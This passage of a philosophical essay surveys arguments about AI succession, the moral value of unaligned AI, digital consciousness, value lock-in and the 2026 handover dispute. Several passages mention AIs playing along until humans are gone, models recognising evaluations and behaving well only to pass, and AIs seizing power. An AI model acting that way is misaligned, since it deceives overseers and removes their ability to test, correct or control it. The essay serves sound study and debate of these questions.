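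The institute's open letter of March 2023, which Tegmark helped to organise, makes the same point about consent. It asks whether we should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and says such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Under these terms, even a laboratory with a perfect safety record would need public support.

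Getting humanity's consent to leave the world to AIs would be hard. Eight billion people will never agree unanimously, and a majority vote would let some people give up everyone else's place in the world. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark imagines people contentedly leaving the Earth to AIs they cherish as their descendants, but he raises the problem that the AIs might only be playing along until the last people have gone. People's consent may also mean little if a superintelligence talked them into it.

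Consent also doesn't rule out succession altogether, since a well-informed humanity might one day choose it. People who would object even then need an argument from loyalty. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, argues that countless generations struggled and sacrificed to get us here, and that going extinct would betray them. He adds that most people want their children to inherit the future. Someone might reply that we inherit our grandparents' hopes only loosely, and that many of them would have hated the world we made. That seems right about their particular opinions, but it is less persuasive about their wish to have descendants at all.

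### Whether refusal is speciesist

According to a news report quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Page called Musk a speciesist, and Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human". Yudkowsky and Soares needn't accept the label, because they would welcome a conscious, kind machine and mourn a universe full of identical, unfeeling humans. Soares compares himself to a citizen who sincerely rejects nationalism. The citizen's view comes from being raised in a particular country but doesn't favour that country, and a standard can likewise come from human brains without favouring humans.

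The charge of prejudice has more force against the argument from loyalty to humanity. The philosopher Bernard Williams responded to it in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He imagined wise, benevolent aliens who conclude, after fair consideration, that the universe would be better off without us, and some people who agree to help them. Williams thought the right question for these collaborators was "Which side are you on?" He argued that being human gives us a reason to stand by one another, whether or not we are the best creatures in the universe.

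Peter Singer objected that a racist could ask the same thing. He is right that loyalty to a group can't justify everything, and people who tortured an AI with interests of its own out of solidarity with their species would wrong it. But people who refuse to disappear are claiming much less. A man can refuse to give up his life to make room for someone happier without claiming to be worth more, and he can grant the other person the same right. The same is true of a community that wants to keep governing itself. This answers the charge of speciesism on survival and self-government, but it doesn't entitle people to own conscious AIs or to keep every other kind of mind out of the universe forever.

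### Carlsmith on trust and liberal boundaries

In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the fear of misaligned AI seriously but worries about where the reasoning behind it leads. He calls Yudkowsky's outlook "deep atheism", a fundamental mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence. On this view, nature doesn't care about us, and intelligence alone doesn't make a mind good. If we can trust neither, this reasoning implies that someone with the right values should take control of the future, and Carlsmith asks who that would be.

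The usual explanation of why small differences in values matter so much starts with an AI whose goal agrees fairly well with ours in ordinary situations. If the AI is powerful enough to search a vastly larger range of possibilities, it will pick whatever scores highest on its own goal. That choice will probably lie far outside ordinary situations, where the two goals may have little to do with each other. If so, the world it picks will score no better on our goal than one picked at random. Researchers call this extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

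The argument applies to people as well as machines. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endlessly repeated bliss or a life of perfect illusions, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of a ruined future. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most things in daily life. But with unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it of life. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree slightly about what perfect happiness is. Taken far enough, the argument implies that people should trust nobody but themselves, and perhaps not even their future selves.

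Carlsmith doesn't think Yudkowsky goes that far, and he doesn't want to either. One way to avoid that conclusion is to suppose that people's values would converge if everyone reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith points out that this prediction is convenient and that nobody has properly defended it. Value may also be less fragile than Yudkowsky thinks. The researcher Katja Grace notes that a face without a nose barely looks like a face, yet AI image generators trained on faces almost never leave out the nose. Leaving out part of human values could likewise be disastrous but unlikely to result from training.

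Carlsmith puts more weight on the extraordinary power that the thought experiment gives to a single agent. We don't normally ask whether a neighbour would make a good dictator of the universe, because laws and other people's strength keep the neighbour in check. He therefore treats alignment partly as a balance-of-power problem. He doesn't think having many AIs would solve it, because a world of AIs competing to make staples and thumbtacks might be diverse but have no living people, so someone who cares about good things has to keep enough power to protect them.

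In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith asks how we should treat AIs that don't share our values (Clippy is the paperclip-making AI). He thinks people often lump together two fears: that AIs will kill us and take our property, and that their values will steer the future. Nearly every human society forbids killing and theft, but a liberal society objects much less to someone who merely has different values. Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose main goal is to fill their own garages with paperclips. Their neighbours may think this is wasteful, but they have no right to take the paperclips away.

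Human values include rules for living with those who don't share them. For Carlsmith, being nice means giving some weight to what others want because they want it. He would not kill or enslave minds with alien goals, and would help them when doing so requires little sacrifice. This is a better ideal than a contest over whose preferences should determine what fills the galaxies. It also weakens Faggella's objection that human values leave no room for anything new, because a human-aligned AI could leave large parts of the universe to others.

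The comparison between misaligned AIs and the paperclip sect has a limit, which Carlsmith partly concedes when he stresses that such AIs may be nothing like the sect. The sect grows slowly and can't overpower the police. AIs that copied themselves a million times a day could buy most of the world without breaking a law, and liberal tolerance offers little guidance on what to do then. In his essays on gentleness, Carlsmith also warns of its risks with the example of Timothy Treadwell, who lived among Alaskan bears until one ate him. He ends the series wary of too much control, but he doesn't recommend trusting AIs that may be dangerous.

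### Torres and Kulveit on the movement

Émile Torres criticizes both succession and much of the alignment camp. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL" for a cluster of ideologies that runs from transhumanism to longtermism. Torres describes a two-step agenda in Silicon Valley to create posthumans and then let them replace us. Supporters of the "coexistence view" accept only the first step. Torres thinks coexistence is implausible because posthumans would have no use for ordinary people, who would consume resources and get in the way. On this view, even aligned AI could lead to human extinction.

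The evidence for the first step is good. OpenAI's Sam Altman has argued that people must merge with machines to survive, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that digital minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Soares goes further, saying that in the long run we might replace ourselves with an entirely new sort of mind. A future "aligned with human values" does not necessarily mean a future of ordinary humans.

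The second step is mostly Torres's inference. Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. Whether posthumans would get rid of us depends on what they value, which alignment is supposed to influence. How a species ends also matters. If almost everyone freely chose to become something else, and the last few who declined died comfortably of old age, humanity would end as a biological species without anyone being killed or overruled. Torres could fairly answer that people who have to compete with uploaded minds for work may not be choosing very freely.

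In a LessWrong post, Kulveit argues that the idea of succession spreads because it is comforting. That comfort matters most to researchers who believe AI could end humanity but work to make it more capable, since they also want to believe they are good people. He thinks comforting ideas are easy to build from familiar attitudes, such as disgust at human cruelty and the belief that history has a direction. Chatbots may also help the idea spread, since a persona that persuades users it is conscious gets more attention and protection from them, although AI companies often train against such claims.

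Readers of the post noticed that the same method can be applied to beliefs on Kulveit's side. Believing in AI doom lets people feel they know a momentous secret, and someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain needn't feel responsible for failing to prevent it. Kulveit agrees that the spread of those beliefs is also worth studying. If he is right about why belief in succession spreads, its popularity among AI researchers is weak evidence for it, but that doesn't weaken Hanson's argument about drifting values.

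Kulveit's better argument is that successionists often conclude more than their premise supports. They begin with the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, which is hard to deny, and then treat it as support for the succession that present-day companies are likely to produce if nobody stops them. A person can accept the modest claim and still think that the AI we are about to build would be a terrible successor.

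## Where the two sides part: the worth of other minds, and whether the choice must be final

Kulveit's terrible successor and Faggella's worthy one could both be AIs that nobody managed to align. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, discussed this difference in a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He uses "unaligned" narrowly, to mean that an AI isn't trying to do what its operators want, so an unaligned AI might still want something good.

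### Deserving sympathy and deserving the future

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake, and an AI might be one if it could suffer. Christiano warns against concluding from this that the AI would be a good successor. A good successor needs preferences that we would be glad to see satisfied. It would be wrong to torture a cruel dictator, because he is a moral patient, but that is no reason to leave him in charge. An AI with no experiences could in principle be a better successor, if it wanted a universe full of flourishing people. Christiano cares mostly about what an AI wants, because a powerful AI's preferences would shape everything that came after it.

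Some people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks this feeling comes from comparing AIs to children, and he thinks corporations are just as good a comparison. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising profit, or some distorted remnant of that goal. He says this could be valuable, but that its value certainly isn't obvious.

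Christiano also describes a case in which giving the world to an unaligned AI might be reasonable. Suppose people could rerun evolution inside a computer until it produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. They could test whether the civilisation would hand control to simulated aliens of its own rather than risk extinction, and give it the real world only if it would. His reason is a version of the golden rule, since we might be somebody else's simulated civilisation. One reader objected that predicting an alien society could be as hard as aligning an AI. The aliens might also realise they were in a simulation and behave well until they got out.

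Christiano would rather build aligned AI even if a good successor were available. His reason, according to *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a commentary on the essay, is that aligned AI keeps our options open and leaves time to think before doing anything irreversible. The unaligned good successor is his plan B in case alignment turns out to be too hard.

### Barnett's challenge to utilitarians

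Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, is much less sure that human control is preferable. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considers total utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much well-being as possible, whoever has it. On this view, a satisfied AI counts as much as an equally satisfied person. Aligning AI with human preferences therefore helps only if it leads to more well-being overall, and Barnett finds the evidence for that weak.

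Aligned AIs may be no more likely to be conscious than unaligned ones, so consciousness may not be a reason to prefer them. Developers would probably train both on much the same data, and an odd goal doesn't rule out experience. Barnett compares an AI's desire for paperclips to a person's desire for a luxury watch, which may look arbitrary but can still bring real satisfaction. He also points out that octopuses and humans are both probably conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each lineage, it may not be a rare accident.

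Alignment might also help if people were especially keen to fill the universe with happy minds, but few people are total utilitarians. Birth rates are falling, and most of the animals people breed are raised for food. People also like to keep nature wild, whereas a utilitarian might prefer data centres full of happy AIs. Unaligned AIs that had learned moral concepts from human writing could be more utilitarian than people are.

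Barnett concludes that alignment work is plausibly about neutral for a total utilitarian. *The standard case for delaying AI* extends the argument to delay, and attributes support for delay mainly to a preference for the human species. But Barnett isn't only a utilitarian, and he thinks alignment is clearly good for people alive now. In another forum exchange, he guessed that unaligned AI would have 15% of the value of aligned AI if either were built tomorrow. He is also willing to give unaligned AIs legal rights and some control of the future, and in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* he compares them to children who don't share all their parents' values.

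The best reply to his utilitarian argument is that people usually get much more of something when someone is trying to produce it. A mind designed to have a wonderful life could contain far more well-being, for the same computing power, than one whose experiences are a by-product of making paperclips. So it matters most who would deliberately create good lives, and we know that some humans would.

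Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made this argument with a toy model in reply to Barnett. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including Shah's. An AI aligned with humanity gives each of these equal weight, so Shah's values get 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds *S* sets of values drawn at random from the million. The chance that Shah's are among them is *S*/1,000,000, and if they are, they get a weight of 1/*S*, so on average they get 1/1,000,000. In this model, anyone who has some of humanity's values, including utilitarians, should expect an aligned AI to give those values a thousand times more weight than an unaligned one would.

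The factor of a thousand depends on the random draw, which Barnett disputes. If training on human writing gave the AI an even chance of keeping Shah's values as one set among a thousand, their expected weight would be 1/2,000, and aligned AI would be only twice as good. The reply therefore works in Barnett's own terms, but its strength depends on whether AIs pick up our values along with our concepts.

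Barnett also asked whether Shah should worry equally about the next generation of humans. Shah replied that he would if they thought glory lay only in war and enslaving their enemies, but that he expects to have more in common with future people than with an unaligned AI. Another reader pointed out that if AIs turn out to deserve the universe, people can let them have it later. Barnett objected that this trusts humanity to choose well. This requires only fairly modest trust, because an AI that has seized power is much less likely to hand it back.

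### What is known about digital minds

If no digital mind can feel anything, a universe containing only AIs has no happiness in it. Barnett's argument then fails for anyone who thinks well-being requires experience, and Christiano's good successor would have to keep biological beings around. If digital minds commonly do have experiences, much more of value could survive a failure of alignment, and keeping AIs in service forever could be a wrong on an enormous scale.

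Butlin, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, look for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. According to global workspace theory, for example, the brain makes a small amount of information available to all its specialised parts at once. An AI with a similar workspace would be a better candidate for consciousness than one without it. But the method assumes that the right computation is enough for consciousness, so someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body can reject it.

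A different approach is to check whether an AI's reports about itself are accurate. In *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025) inserted the internal pattern for a concept into models' processing and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is evidence of a limited and unreliable ability to monitor internal states, but an AI could have that ability without feeling anything. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain.

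This uncertainty makes control morally risky. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid mistreating them while also keeping unaligned ones from threatening humanity. Confining, monitoring and retraining an AI is ordinary engineering if the AI is a tool, but could be a serious wrong if it is a moral patient. A government may quarantine people who might be infectious, even though they have done nothing wrong, but it owes them decent conditions and release once it knows they are safe. Permanently binding an AI would be like a quarantine that rules out release.

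### Value lock-in

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, have worried about making the choice permanent for reasons that don't depend on AIs having feelings. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2022) argues that most past generations held some moral views we now find appalling, and that we are unlikely to be the first to get everything right. If people had fixed their values two hundred years ago, slavery might still be legal.

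Earlier rulers struggled to make their values permanent because they died and their successors reinterpreted their wishes. AI could remove this problem. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution could store a detailed set of values digitally without error, consult AIs that understood them perfectly, and use other AIs to enforce them. Without serious rivals, such an institution might last for millions of years or longer.

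The worry applies to kind values too. People could build a rich, peaceful society and still be wrong about digital minds, and locking in that mistake might outweigh everything they got right. This supports Faggella's objection to permanent binding, though a successor could also lock in mistakes.

A society can't avoid lock-in altogether. To keep its moral options open, it has to stop anyone from closing them, and that may take rules that are very hard to change. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. A ban on seizing absolute power would lock in one rule, but it would leave far more moral questions open than a complete moral code would.

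### Aiming at values nobody has worked out yet

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to aim AI at human values without fixing people's present opinions in place. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agree and hold back where they conflict or where it can't predict them confidently. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure that could be replaced if people's extrapolated wishes were for something else.

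CEV fixes whose wishes count and how the AI extrapolates them, but leaves the conclusions open. If people would on reflection want to give way to better minds, a correct CEV would allow it. But small choices in the procedure might change the result. Someone has to decide whether to include animals or digital minds, and in what order people learn new facts, because the order may affect what they end up believing. People's wishes might not converge, as Carlsmith warns, or might converge on something cruel. Yudkowsky later advised against making CEV the goal of the first advanced AI, because it would be so hard to get right.

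In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers a more radical alternative called "moral rightness", in which the makers tell an AI to do whatever is morally right and leave it to work out what that is. Human wishes get no special authority, so nobody has to choose whose wishes to extrapolate. This would suit a successionist who sincerely accepted that they might be wrong, because the AI would replace humanity only if doing so were morally right.

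There may be no moral facts for the AI to find. The makers could add a fallback, such as CEV, but they would still need to convey what they mean by "right", and an AI that slightly misunderstood the word could confidently do terrible things. Even if the proposal worked as intended, the result could be bad for people. In Bostrom's example, morality requires as much pleasure as possible, so the AI might turn everything, including us, into whatever matter produces pleasure most efficiently. He suggests that we might reasonably prefer to keep the Milky Way for ourselves and give up the other galaxies. His compromise, "moral permissibility", would let the AI follow humanity's CEV as long as it did nothing morally wrong.

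Neither CEV nor moral rightness ties AI to today's human values, but either could still be final in practice. If the makers specified the goal badly and nobody could correct the AI, the goal's theoretical openness to new moral ideas would not help.

### How good a test would have to be

An invented example shows what waiting might be worth. Suppose a future directed by humans has a value of 1, and a future directed by a successor AI has a value of 10 if the AI is worthy and 0 if it isn't. The probability that it is worthy is 0.05. People can release the AI now, bind it permanently, or keep control until they have a test for worthiness and release it only if it passes.

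| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release immediately | 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0 | 0.5 |
| Bind permanently | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 | 1.45 |
| Wait for a test that also passes half of unworthy successors | 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.975 |

With a perfect test, waiting is easily the best policy. With a test that passes every worthy successor but also half of the unworthy ones, waiting is slightly worse than permanent binding. If *f* is the share of unworthy successors that pass, waiting has an expected value of 1.45 − 0.95*f*, which falls to 1, the value of permanent binding, when *f* is about 47%. This limit is high because it assumes that the loss of the human future is the only harm from an unworthy successor. If the successor also filled the universe with suffering, for a value of −1, the break-even rate would be about 24%.

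The example leaves out the harm from delay, which Barnett thinks is large because people alive now would miss longer and richer lives. It also leaves out the chance that a worthy AI fails the test, the wrong of confining one in the meantime, and the possibility that people lose control while they wait. The figure of 10 depends on both sides agreeing on how to value a successor, which they don't.

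Current evidence on testing is not encouraging. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance. Recognising a likely test may not change how a model behaves, but it makes good behaviour weaker evidence, because a model that behaved well only to pass would look the same. The model's written reasoning may not settle the matter, since it can leave out what drove the answer. A test for worthiness would be harder still, because it would have to detect consciousness as well as good intentions.

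### The handover dispute

Handover, in which people choose to put AI in charge, differs from succession because humanity is supposed to survive and benefit. Scott Alexander defended handover in autumn 2026 in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Against Against Handover*. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reads him as favouring the most extreme of five versions, called "God". If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. On this view, people who kept overruling it would mostly replace better decisions with worse ones.

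This argument depends heavily on the condition that people have satisfied themselves that the AI is benevolent. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, doubts that anyone could ever establish this. Even if someone could, Teslo finds it difficult to see what democracy would mean under such an AI, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. People who can't choose their civilisation's direction have lost something, however well the AI looks after them. Teslo keeps this objection separate from the one to successionists, who don't want humanity preserved.

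In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) also dislikes handover but thinks the proposed alternatives are worse or would quickly collapse. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for example, proposes using AIs to monitor other AIs, so that aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones and people stay in charge. Barak accepts that this would require limiting the pace of progress, but doesn't know a good way to set the limit. The only plan Mowshowitz considers less doomed than handover is not building superintelligence. If that is right, a company that rejects handover while racing to build superintelligence has no workable plan.

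The dispute became a corporate one on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills linked this view to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Mills also quoted him as saying that in many other cases people should stay in charge even if they decide less well.

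Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He distinguished an AI that governs from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit remarks by other Anthropic leaders.

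Amodei's distinction works well for a single task, since a passenger in a self-driving car keeps the right to vote on traffic laws. The distinction is harder to maintain when AIs also draft the laws, run the economy and advise the voters. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will still understand finance, politics or science. People might then keep every legal power to overrule AIs without knowing when to use it.
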